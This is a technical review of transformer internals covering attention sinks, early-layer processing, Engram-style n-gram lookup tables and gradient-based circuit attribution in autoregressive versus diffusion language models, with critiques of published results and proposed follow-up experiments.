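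Barbero and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks prevent excessive mixing, in which repeated averaging by attention sublayers makes the tokens' vectors too similar. Attention to a sink leaves less weight for the other tokens, so a change to one token spreads less. Their bound on this spread grows with depth and context length, which suggests that larger models and longer contexts need more sinks.

The Llama 3.1 family fits this prediction. The share of heads that give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average rises from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B. Small models that Barbero and colleagues trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. In Gemma 7B, changing "greatest" to "best" altered the other tokens' vectors much more when the beginning-of-sequence marker was missing. The Gemma test is the least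 convincing, because removing the marker can impair the model's overall performance. In one of Barbero and colleagues' small models, trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

Sun and colleagues (2026) instead think that sinks let heads ignore distant text when only nearby words are useful. In 7-billion-parameter models that they trained from scratch, computing the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 reduced the share of heads with sinks from 46.0% to 13.0%, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. This result is hard to reconcile with the mixing account, under which sinks should be most needed in long texts.

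In another model, each head had a gate that could shrink its output depending on the current token's vector. Only 6.4% of heads had sinks, and perplexity was again 10.1. Gates that ignored the current vector left most sinks in place. Sinks therefore seem to serve as a way to turn heads off in models without such gates. Turning heads off also reduces mixing, so Barbero and colleagues may be right that sinks reduce mixing, even if models don't need sinks to do it.

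The same training experiments separated sinks from massive activations. Adding an extra normalization after each sublayer reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left sinks in 44.7% of heads. Training only on late positions produced fewer sinks but activations as large as 38,470. In Llama 3 8B, however, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues eliminated the first-token sinks by preventing the massive activation. A trained model can therefore depend on massive activations to form sinks, even though a model with a different design can learn to form them another way.

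None of these explanations covers every sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that some models also have sinks whose properties differ from those of the first-token sink. In masked diffusion models, sinks can move between positions. The first token in these models can attend to the rest of the text, so it lacks the cue that autoregressive models use.

### Do early layers mix broadly or work locally?

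Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use massive activations to divide a model into three phases. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention is spread out and mixes information between tokens. This phase can be as short as one layer. From about 20% to 85%, attention sinks limit the mixing and the representations look compressed. In the last layers, the massive activations disappear and attention shifts to nearby tokens to refine the prediction.

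The compression follows mathematically from the size of the first token's vector. Take the matrix whose rows are the vectors of all tokens at one layer. Let $c$ be the squared length of the first row divided by the summed squared lengths of the others, and let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measure how well the others align with it. The share of the matrix's total squared size that lies along its strongest direction is then at least

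$$\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}.$$

If $c$ is 99, this is at least 99% even when all the other vectors are perpendicular to the first. The whole matrix can therefore look compressed even though the other tokens' vectors are as varied as before.

The claim of broad early mixing and the finding by Lad and colleagues that early heads favour nearby tokens can both be true, because they rest on different measurements. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a head divides its attention among many tokens, however far away they are. Ten neighbouring tokens with equal weights give the same entropy as ten distant ones.

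They report early entropy scores above 0.7, but how broad the attention is depends on whether the scores are normalized. Their formula doesn't divide by the maximum possible entropy. If the scores follow that formula and use natural logarithms, a head that splits its attention evenly between two tokens scores about 0.7. If the scores are instead fractions of the maximum, 0.7 in a 100-token text corresponds to an even spread over about 25 tokens.

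A head can also favour nearby tokens while giving some weight to distant ones, as Nanda and colleagues' tests with shortened contexts suggest. Once sinks appear, they can lower both the entropy and the share of attention on nearby words. The two findings are therefore compatible, but "broad mixing" is misleading if it implies that early heads treat near and distant text alike.

The phases also don't mark where detokenization ends. In Llama 2 7B, the second block writes the massive activation, but Busigin and Pinter found that words split into three or more fragments take several more blocks to recombine. To compare how local attention is at each depth, researchers could exclude the sink, rescale the remaining attention weights to sum to one, and measure how far back those weights reach.

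## Giving models a lookup table for local patterns

Experiments on trained models can show which blocks join "po" and "or", but not whether a model needs to use blocks for this. Several groups have tested this by building models that can look up a stored vector for a short run of tokens. "Princess of Wales" means much the same wherever it occurs, so a model could store its meaning instead of rebuilding it over several blocks each time. If early blocks use much of their computation on such patterns, adding a table should improve a model without making it larger. The table should also help most near the input, and the blocks after it should resemble later blocks of an ordinary model.

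The embedding table has one row for each token. Giving every longer sequence its own row is impractical, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion pairs and 2 quadrillion triples. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University that avoids this problem by letting sequences share rows.

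### How Engram retrieves a vector

Engram is an extra module at the start of a few chosen blocks. At each position, it works as follows:

1. It replaces each token's ID with one that ignores capital letters, leading spaces and similar details, so "Apple" with and without a space in front counts as the same token. This shrinks the vocabulary by 23%.
2. It takes the last two IDs as one key and the last three as another. At the end of "po|or", the two-token key is "po" followed by "or".
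3. Eight hash functions turn each key into eight row numbers, one for each of eight tables. Unrelated keys sometimes share a row in one table, but they rarely share rows in all eight.
4. It joins the sixteen retrieved rows into one vector, $e_t$.
5. It multiplies $e_t$ by a matrix $W_V$ and scales the result by a gate, $\alpha_t$, which lies between 0 and 1.
6. A short convolution mixes in the gated vectors from a few earlier positions. The module adds the result to the residual stream before the block's attention and MLP run.

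The gate measures how well the retrieved vector fits the context:

$$\alpha_t=\sigma\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t)\cdot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, $d$ is its number of dimensions, $W_K$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Apart from learned scales, RMSNorm gives every vector a length of $\sqrt d$, so the fraction equals $\sqrt d$ times the cosine similarity of the two vectors. With 2,560 dimensions, a cosine similarity of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93, and −0.05 gives 0.07. Unlike the rows, which depend only on the last few tokens, the gate can depend on any information that earlier blocks have added to $h_t$.

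Cheng and colleagues motivate the design with "Diana, Princess of Wales", a name that Vicuna took about six layers to resolve. A three-token key at "Wales" covers "Princess of Wales" but not "Diana", so the retrieved rows can't identify her. The convolution or later attention would have to add her name.

In the examples that Cheng and colleagues show, the gate opens at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and phrases such as "By the way". Every token has eight gate values, because two blocks contain the module and the model's residual stream has four parallel branches, each with its own gate. The researchers selected the gate values that best matched such patterns, and they note that some branches had no interpretable pattern.

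### A comparison at equal size

Cheng and colleagues added Engram to a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Their baseline had 72 experts in each of its 30 blocks. For the Engram model, they cut this to 55 and used the freed 5.7 billion parameters for tables in the second and fifteenth blocks. Both models have 26.7 billion parameters, use 3.8 billion of them per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

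| Test | Baseline | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| TriviaQA (general facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about often obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

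The gains are larger on reasoning tests than on the two factual recall tests. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the table frees early blocks for other work. The benchmark scores fit that explanation, but they can't show which blocks work differently. The comparison also uses only one training run of each model, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

The loss depended on how much of the parameter budget went to the table instead of to experts. In models with about 10 billion parameters, the best setting gave the table roughly a fifth of the parameters that a token doesn't activate, which reduced the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Giving the table much more made the loss worse again.

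After further training on long texts, the Engram model found several requested items in a long document with 97.0% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for the baseline. An earlier Engram checkpoint with the same pretraining loss as the baseline also outperformed it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table handles local patterns, which leaves attention free for distant text. A more direct test would measure how far back the early heads attend in both models.

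### Which block benefits most

Cheng and colleagues tested a single Engram module at different depths in a 12-block model. Validation loss was lowest, at 1.770, with the module in the second block. The loss was slightly higher with the module in the first block, and it rose as the module moved deeper than the second. Splitting the same table between the second and sixth blocks reduced the loss to 1.768.

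The model without a table had a loss of 1.808, but this comparison is less fair than the one between the larger models. The table added 1.6 billion parameters to a model with 3 billion, so some of the improvement may come from the extra capacity. Comparisons between depths don't have this problem because the table was the same size at every depth.

Cheng and colleagues explain the optimum as a compromise. An early table can supply a pattern before the blocks use computation on it, but the gate needs context to determine whether the pattern fits. In the first block, the module runs before any attention, so the gate depends only on the current token and the retrieved rows. One round of attention seems to provide enough context. Removing the gate's dependence on context at both depths would test this explanation. If it is correct, the first block should then do at least as well as the second.

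Busigin and Pinter report that the second block is also where Llama 2 7B first makes effective use of a word's earlier fragment. The agreement is suggestive, but the models differ greatly, and Cheng and colleagues' explanation for the second block concerns the gate rather than how words form.

*FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a later optimum. Its design builds each stored vector from shared components and gives each component its own gate, so the model can use context to select one meaning of "the bank" and suppress another. In a 24-layer model, performance generally improved as the module moved from the first layers toward the middle, and Yang and colleagues chose layers 10 and 12 (in the paper's numbering). Finer gates may benefit more from context, which would favour later layers. The criteria also differed, as Cheng and colleagues compared validation losses while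 Yang and colleagues weighed perplexity, benchmark accuracy and retrieval from long texts. The early optimum may therefore be specific to Engram's single gate or to the measure used.

Yang and colleagues also reproduced the original Engram. In a model with 340 million parameters, it reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text from 23.19 to 22.29. In a model with 1 billion parameters, perplexity was slightly higher with Engram (15.60) than without it (15.57). These models have ordinary MLPs instead of experts, so the result doesn't directly contradict the larger comparison, but it suggests that a table of local patterns doesn't improve every transformer.

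### Does the table make a model deeper?

Cheng and colleagues argue that Engram effectively deepens a model, because the early blocks of a model with Engram reach a state that an ordinary model reaches later. They used the logit lens to measure the KL divergence between each block's decoded prediction and the model's final prediction. The divergence was lower with Engram, most clearly in the early blocks.

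A table can produce this result without replacing the early blocks' computation. Training can make the row for "New York" directly promote likely next tokens, much as the bigram subnetwork promotes "York" after "New". The decoded prediction would then look more like the final one, even if the later blocks still did as much computation as before.

Their other evidence comes from centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same inputs. Let $X$ hold one layer's vectors for these inputs, one per row, and let $Y$ hold the other layer's. The matrices $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$ then give the similarity of every pair of inputs in each layer, and CKA measures how well they agree:

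$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

In its basic form, HSIC centres both matrices, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so CKA resembles a correlation. CKA equals 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale.

For each layer of the Engram model, Cheng and colleagues found the five most similar layers of the baseline and averaged their layer numbers, weighted by similarity. Layer 5 of the Engram model corresponded to about layer 12 of the baseline. They conclude that Engram is "functionally equivalent" to a deeper model.

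A high CKA score doesn't show that two layers do the same job, because CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the vectors vary most. Suppose one layer has two independent directions, with variances of 100 and 1, and another layer has only the first. Their CKA would be about 0.99995, but if later blocks depend on the missing direction to choose the next token, the second layer can't replace the first.

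The claim is also limited because Cheng and colleagues compared hidden states only at the last tokens of named entities, where a table of short phrases should help most. Both layers may have identified the entity, but the baseline's twelfth layer has had seven more rounds of attention to gather information from the rest of the text. The result could be quite different at common words or punctuation.

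The averaging can also distort the match. An average over five different layers can't be much below 3, so the first layer would appear to match a deeper one even if the two models were identical. This alone can't make layer 5 appear to match layer 12. But if many middle layers are almost equally similar, small differences could decide which five enter the average. Comparing two baselines from separate training runs would show how large such shifts are without Engram.

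To test function directly, researchers could convert the Engram model's vectors after layer 5 with a linear map, feed them into the baseline's layer 13 and measure the loss. If the predictions remained good on ordinary text, that would show that the baseline's later layers can use the early Engram state in place of their normal input. Researchers could also remove several blocks from the Engram model's design and train it again to see whether it could match a deeper model without a table.

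### Tables indexed by the current token

Other designs look up only the current token, so "or" gets the same entries in "poor" and "error", just as it gets the same embedding. If these designs work as well as Engram, its benefit may come more from adding many parameters that take little compute than from recognizing local patterns.

Tseng and De Sa (2026), in *L3*, give each token its own set of stored vectors and let the hidden state choose among them. For a hidden state $x$ and a token $t$, the layer computes

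$$\mathrm{L3}(x,t)=W_{\mathrm{mix}}\begin{bmatrix}\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(W_{\mathrm{up}}V_t^\top\,\mathrm{softmax}(K_t x)\big)\\ x\end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrices $K_t$ and $V_t$ hold the keys and values stored for token $t$. The softmax turns the match between $x$ and each key into a weight. This works like attention, except that the keys come from a table instead of from other positions. $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{mix}}$ convert the weighted values and combine them with the hidden state.

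L3 gives a token more vectors if many common token sequences end with it. Tseng and De Sa found these sequences by adapting a text-compression algorithm. With 710,000 vectors for a vocabulary of 180,000, "then" gets 512 and "orm" gets one. Allocating vectors this way roughly doubled L3's perplexity advantage over an ordinary model, compared with giving every token the same number. Local context therefore seems to matter in L3 too, although L3 looks up vectors using only one token.

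At sizes up to 2.6 billion active parameters, L3 outperformed ordinary models that use the same amount of computation and mixture-of-experts models with the same share of inactive parameters. Tseng and De Sa think the large table is the main reason both L3 and Engram work, and their experiments suggest that the two improve similarly with size. They leave a full comparison for later work, so we don't yet know how much the multi-token keys contribute.

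STEM puts the table inside the MLP. As Yang and colleagues describe it, STEM replaces the output of the up-projection with a stored vector $u_t$ for the current token:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x,t)=W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x)\odot u_t\big).$$

The hidden state still controls the gate, so a token's effect can vary with context. Google's Gemma 3n also stores vectors for single tokens and supplies them at several layers. LongCat-Flash-Lite uses longer keys but adds the result to the input embeddings, before any context is available.

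| Design | Index | Where the result enters | How context affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engram | Last two and three tokens | Before attention in selected blocks | One gate scales the whole vector |
| FactorEngram | Current token; last two and three tokens | Before attention in middle layers | A separate gate for each component |
| L3 | Current token | Between blocks | Hidden state weights the token's stored vectors |
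| STEM | Current token | Inside the MLP | The MLP's gate scales each entry |
| Gemma 3n | Current token | At several layers | A gate scales each entry |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | Short token sequences | At the input embeddings | No gate |

Yang and colleagues tested single-token keys and longer keys in the same design. Removing single-token entries from FactorEngram raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 21.29 to 22.74. Adding them to Engram barely changed perplexity (from 22.29 to 22.32) but improved retrieval from long texts. Single tokens and longer sequences may therefore help for different reasons, and how much each helps depends on the gate.

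### Deployed models and what their tables store

At least one large released model now uses Engram. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes a model of the same name with 552 billion parameters in the main network and another 196 billion in Engram. The report also describes many other changes to the design and training data, so the model's benchmark scores can't isolate Engram's contribution.

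*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how this model uses its tables. The Engram modules are in blocks 2 and 15, as in the earlier 26.7-billion-parameter model, but they also use four-token keys and have no convolution. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar module in block 2 only. Engineering may have influenced both developers' choice of the second block. Cheng and colleagues note that the table can stay in ordinary computer memory if the model has time to fetch the rows while earlier blocks run, so a table stored this way can't be at the very start of the network.

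When Chen and colleagues set all the stored rows to zero, accuracy on PopQA fell by 36.8 points from 52.4% in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and by 12.9 points from 39.6% in the Qwen model. Cheng and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their own model, which kept 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81–93% of its reading comprehension scores. They conclude that the table is the main store of factual knowledge.

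Without its table, the Engram model would score about 15 on TriviaQA, but a baseline of equal size that never had a table scored 48.8. This suggests the narrower conclusion that the Engram model came to keep many facts in its table, although an ordinary model can store most of them in its experts. Cheng and colleagues also caution that deleting the table gives the remaining blocks unfamiliar inputs.

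Judging by its gates, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash seems to use its table more for rare names than for the stock phrases that helped motivate Engram. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate in block 2 is 0.035 at "The" but between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three fragments of "Pianoplayers". The two-token key for "The" occurred about half a million times in a sample of text, and those for the fragments at most 15 times. Across PopQA questions, gates in that block tended to be smaller for more frequent two-token keys (a rank correlation of −0.40).

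Chen and colleagues also measured how much the gate for a given row changes with context. For each row, they divided the summed squares of the gates in a strong use (the 90th percentile of its uses) by those in a weak use (the 10th percentile). In English reading passages, the typical ratio was 2.0 in block 2 and 4.3 in block 15. The gate is more selective in the later block, as Cheng and colleagues' compromise predicts. The difference may be unusually large in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, because its first two blocks attend only to a limited window of recent text.

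### When training closes the gate

In Metis-1.6, training made a similar table almost useless. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes the two Metis-1.6 models, both built by a single researcher: Logos, with 10.2 billion parameters, and Praxis, with 2.9 billion. Each had tables for two- and three-token sequences, which added 1.77 billion parameters to Logos. After pretraining, the average gate value was between 0.0001 and 0.0031 at every point where the tables fed into the model.

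Deleting the tables had almost no effect. On pretraining text, Logos scored 0.733898 bits per byte with its table and 0.733894 without it. On text from later training, the released version did very slightly better without the table, so Vollmer left it out of the release.

Vollmer suggests two causes. Most layers in these models use Mamba-2, a state-space design that includes a convolution over the last four positions. The table first contributes in the third block, after two such layers have run, so they may already have combined the nearby tokens. If this is right, the result supports the idea that early layers handle local patterns, but it also shows that a convolution, which takes little compute, may handle them as well as a large table.

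The other suggested cause is that too many sequences share rows. Each table in Logos has about 1.7 million rows, compared with roughly 16 million in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 20 million in the Qwen model. But Chen and colleagues describe a small study, Engram-Nine, in which giving the most frequent sequences their own rows did not lower the loss for the same number of parameters. Vollmer did not test either cause separately.

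The gate itself may be a third cause. Engram compares the hidden state with the retrieved vector, whereas Metis compares it with a fixed learned vector:

$$g_t=\sigma\left(\frac{h_t\cdot v}{\sqrt d}+b\right).$$

This gate can't detect that a particular row is wrong for the context. If many rows contain noise from unrelated sequences, the simplest way to reduce the damage is to lower $b$ and close the gate everywhere. Giving Metis the original Engram gate would test this. Vollmer also found that the training program had used a different optimizer than intended, and warns that all conclusions about the architecture depend on it.

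### Does the stored content matter?

In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested Engram in a model that generates images as sequences of tokens, each representing a small patch. They moved between 10% and 83% of the parameters into the tables. Every version had a worse FID than the ordinary model of the same size. FID is a standard measure of image quality that compares the statistics of generated and real images.

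They then fixed the gate at the same value for all tokens. Fully closing it ruined the images, raising FID from 4.89 to 115 (lower is better). A constant gate of 0.10 gave an FID of 4.49, slightly better than the learned gate. The model therefore needed some input from the module but gained nothing from adjusting the gate for each token.

In their most informative experiment, they filled the table with random numbers before training and never updated them. The model's FID was only 0.10 worse than with a learned table. Yet replacing a learned table with random numbers after training severely disrupted the predictions. The rest of a model can therefore come to depend on the particular contents of a table, even if it could have learned to do almost as well with random ones. The large drops in performance from zeroing Engram in language models may partly reflect the same dependence.

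Wang and colleagues conclude that the extra pathway matters more than what the table stores. The experiment shows that the rows don't need learned content, but the model may still use them to tell short sequences apart. A fixed random table gives each sequence a recognizable code, and later layers can learn what that code means, much as Zhong and Andreas's random transformers could compute useful functions once their embeddings had been trained.

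Wang and colleagues tried to test this by replacing the retrieved rows with rows for tokens from other images. Predictions changed equally whether the other image showed the same kind of object or a different kind, and they take this as evidence against retrieval. But two images of dogs can have different patches at the same position, so both kinds of replacement may have supplied the wrong local pattern. The replacements also changed more than a third of the model's five most likely tokens on average, so the rows did affect its predictions.

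Image patches may also gain less from a table than names do, because a short run of patches has no associated fact comparable to who wrote a particular novel. Training a language model with a frozen random table would help separate the two explanations. If the model matched Engram on both loss and rare facts, the benefit would come mainly from the pathway and the codes that identify each sequence. If it matched on loss but failed on rare facts, the learned rows would matter mainly as a store of knowledge.

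## Where attribution falls in diffusion language models

Gradient-based attribution needs far fewer runs than removing or patching a model's parts one at a time, so researchers can use it to score every connection in a large model. Kong and colleagues did this for two autoregressive models and the diffusion models trained from them. In the diffusion models, much of the credit moved to the first few blocks on some tasks but not on others. How to interpret this shift in terms of what the early blocks do depends on how the method calculates the scores.

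### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount, so it can be zero even for an input that matters. Suppose a function $F(x)$ equals $x$ up to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, although changing $x$ to 0 would lower $F$ from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

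$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in $F$. With several inputs, the scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness.

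The scores also depend on the baseline. An input that has the same value in the baseline gets a score of zero, even if the model would do much worse without it.

### Scoring every connection

To find the circuit a model uses for a task, researchers score the model's edges. The edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is the part of $v$'s input that $u$ wrote into the residual stream. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the smallest GPT-2, and patching each one takes a separate run.

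Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It compares a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", with a corrupted one, such as "The key on the cabinet", and gives each edge the score

$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v L(z).$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, $z$ stands for the clean prompt's embeddings, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$'s input. If the corruption changes $u$'s output by $(0.5,-1)$ and the gradient is $(2,0.5)$, the score is 0.5, so corrupting this edge should raise the loss by about 0.5.

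This estimate fails where the gradient is flat, so Hanna and colleagues combined it with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ inputs on the line from the corrupted prompt's embeddings $z'$ to the clean ones:

$$(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(z'+\frac{k}{m}(z-z')\Big).$$

They used five steps. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a version that scores whole components instead of edges.

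On six tasks in GPT-2, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the effects of actual patching. On subject–verb agreement, EAP-IG gave a high score to an important early edge, from the embeddings to the first MLP. Plain edge attribution patching missed this edge, and its circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. High scores at the very bottom of the network therefore occur in autoregressive models as well as diffusion models.

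EAP-IG scores can't be read as shares of the output, because completeness doesn't hold for them. When information passes from the embeddings to an early MLP, then to a late head and on to the output, it can add to the scores of all three edges.

### A centre of gravity

Kong and colleagues keep the 1,000 edges with the largest scores in each model. They score each component by adding up its incoming and outgoing edges in this set, and $A_l$ is the total for all components in layer $l$. The centre of gravity is the average layer number, weighted by these totals:

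$$\mathrm{CoG}=\frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l}.$$

Imagine a circuit with a head in layer 2, an MLP in layer 4 and another head in layer 12. The edge from the embeddings to the early head scores 6, the edge from that head to the MLP scores 3, the edge from the MLP to the late head scores 2, and the edge from the late head to the output scores 4. The three components then score 9, 5 and 6, and the centre of gravity is

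$$\frac{2\cdot 9+4\cdot 5+12\cdot 6}{9+5+6}=\frac{110}{20}=5.5,$$

although the circuit has nothing in layers 5 to 11.

Kong and colleagues select edges by magnitude, but their formula as printed adds signed scores, so negative scores can distort the average further. If the edge to the output scored −4 because it worked against the correct answer, the late head would score −2 and the centre would drop to about 1.2, lower than any component in the circuit.

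For comparison, if all edges in LLaMA-2 7B had equal attribution scores, every layer would have the same total. The centre would then be 15.5 in the paper's numbering, which runs from 0 to 31.

### Two pairs of models on four tasks

The comparison pairs Qwen2.5-7B with Dream and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA, on four tasks:

- **Indirect-object identification:** after reading that John and Mary went to the store and John gave a toy to someone, name Mary.
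- **Greater-Than:** give a year later than the one in the prompt.
- **Countdown:** combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, such as 6 × (8 − 4) for 24.
- **Semantic infilling:** supply a missing phrase from the text on both sides of it.

Kong and colleagues class indirect-object identification and Greater-Than as causal, because the text before the answer largely determines it. They class Countdown and infilling as global, because the answer depends on the whole sequence. The table gives the results from the fourth version of their paper. Overlap is the number of edges or components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The centres use the paper's layer numbers, so adding one gives the block number.

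| Task | Models | Edge overlap | Component overlap | Centre, autoregressive | Centre, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen / Dream | 0.193 | 0.105 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 0.124 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-Than | Qwen / Dream | 0.290 | 0.515 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-Than | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 0.117 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen / Dream | 0.008 | 0.093 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
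| Countdown | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 0.081 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen / Dream | 0.225 | 0.429 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 0.124 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

On Countdown and infilling, the centre of attribution moves about ten layers earlier, to layer 4 or 5. It moves four to six layers earlier on Greater-Than and two to three later on indirect objects. Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training keeps the inherited circuit where it suits the task and moves computation into the early layers when the task requires global planning.

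The depths are similar in the two pairs, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one model. But the tasks also differ in answer length, which is one token for indirect objects, two for Greater-Than, three or four for infilling, and 12 or 13 for Countdown. The diffusion models used one denoising step per token. With a single mask at the end of the text, a diffusion model does almost the same job as an autoregressive one. The early shift could therefore come from having several masked positions, whether or not the task needs planning. A test with one-token gaps in the middle of sentences would separate the two explanations, because the answer would depend on the text on both sides but fill only one mask.

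The division into causal and global tasks is based on Dream's own predictions. Kong and colleagues measured how Dream's uncertainty about the answer (its entropy) changes when the model can use all the surrounding text instead of only the preceding text. Entropy fell by 0.42 on Countdown and 0.60 on infilling, but rose by 0.75 on indirect objects and 0.80 on Greater-Than. With ideal predictions, extra context can't raise the average uncertainty, so the increases must partly reflect errors in Dream's estimates.

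### Which connections survive

Edge overlap isn't consistently higher on causal tasks than on global ones. Dream shares more edges with Qwen on infilling (0.225) than on indirect objects (0.193), although its centre of gravity moves much further on infilling. In the LLaMA pair, overlap is higher on both causal tasks than on either global one, but the highest value is only 0.088.

For indirect objects and Countdown, the paper lists each model's 30 heaviest edges. The table compares how many of these each pair of models shares with the number shared among all 1,000 edges. The second number is calculated from the reported overlap.

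| Models | Task | Shared among 1,000 edges | Shared among the top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen / Dream | Indirect object | About 324 | 3 |
| Qwen / Dream | Countdown | About 16 | 12 |
| LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | Indirect object | About 162 | 20 |
| LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | Countdown | About 62 | 3 |

DiffuLLaMA keeps most of LLaMA's top edges on indirect objects and few on Countdown, which supports the paper's account. The Qwen pair shows the opposite. On Countdown, where Kong and colleagues say that the diffusion models abandon inherited pathways, Dream keeps 12 of Qwen's 30 heaviest edges. Ten of those 12 are in the last few blocks, and most of the ten lead directly to the output.

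Dream's Countdown circuit has the same problem as the made-up one. Its centre of gravity falls in blocks 3 to 21, but none of its 30 heaviest edges involves a component in those blocks. Fourteen of these edges are in the first two blocks, and the other 16 are in blocks 22 to 28 or lead from there to the output. The low average must come mainly from the 970 lighter edges, so it would be wrong to say that Dream's late blocks matter little on this task.

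Even 62 shared edges is far more than chance would produce, although some connections near the input may be important for almost any task. LLaMA-2 7B has about 1.6 million edges, counted the same way as GPT-2's, so two random sets of 1,000 would typically share one edge or none. But Hanna and colleagues often found edge overlaps of 0.05 to 0.15 between circuits for different tasks in the same GPT-2 model, and LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA overlap about that much on the same task. This comparison is rough because the circuits in GPT-2 had different sizes.

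The circuits are also incomplete. Faithfulness measures how much of a model's performance remains when every edge outside the circuit is set to its value from the corrupted prompt. A score of 0 means performance equal to that on the corrupted prompt, and 1 means performance equal to the full model's. The 1,000-edge circuits of Kong and colleagues score 0.6. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges, whereas 1,000 edges are about 0.06% of LLaMA-2's.

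Hanna and colleagues also warn against inferring shared mechanisms from overlap. Their circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category shared 58% of their components. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Researchers could similarly test more directly whether diffusion training preserves a circuit by keeping only the edges of LLaMA-2's circuit intact in DiffuLLaMA and measuring how well the model still performs.

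### What the ablations add

Kong and colleagues removed the edges that both models in a pair use for indirect objects. Accuracy fell to 28.1%, compared with 92.4% after removing the same number of random unshared edges. The shared edges are clearly important. But an edge that scores highly in both models is likely to have a large effect in each, so unshared edges with equally high scores would have been a fairer control.

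On Countdown, zeroing the highest-ranked attention heads and MLP dimensions in layers 2–8 of the diffusion model (the third to ninth blocks) cut accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions, or of components in layers 16–24, left it at 89.4%. The high early scores therefore aren't just an artefact of the gradients. The fragility of the first block can't explain the result either, because the test left out the first two blocks.

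However, if the model was Dream, the late control (layers 16–24) left out the last three MLPs, whose edges to the output rank highest on Dream's Countdown list. Zeroing those MLPs might also have done severe damage.

More seriously, Kong and colleagues report no matching ablation in Qwen or LLaMA-2. If zeroing the same early components harmed those models just as much, the dependence on them would predate diffusion training, and the shift in attribution would need another explanation.

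The paper calls the result unambiguous causal evidence that the early layers carry out the core logic of global planning. The result shows that the model needs these components, but the model would need them just as much if they only read the numbers in the prompt and later blocks worked out the expression.

### Labels for the first five blocks

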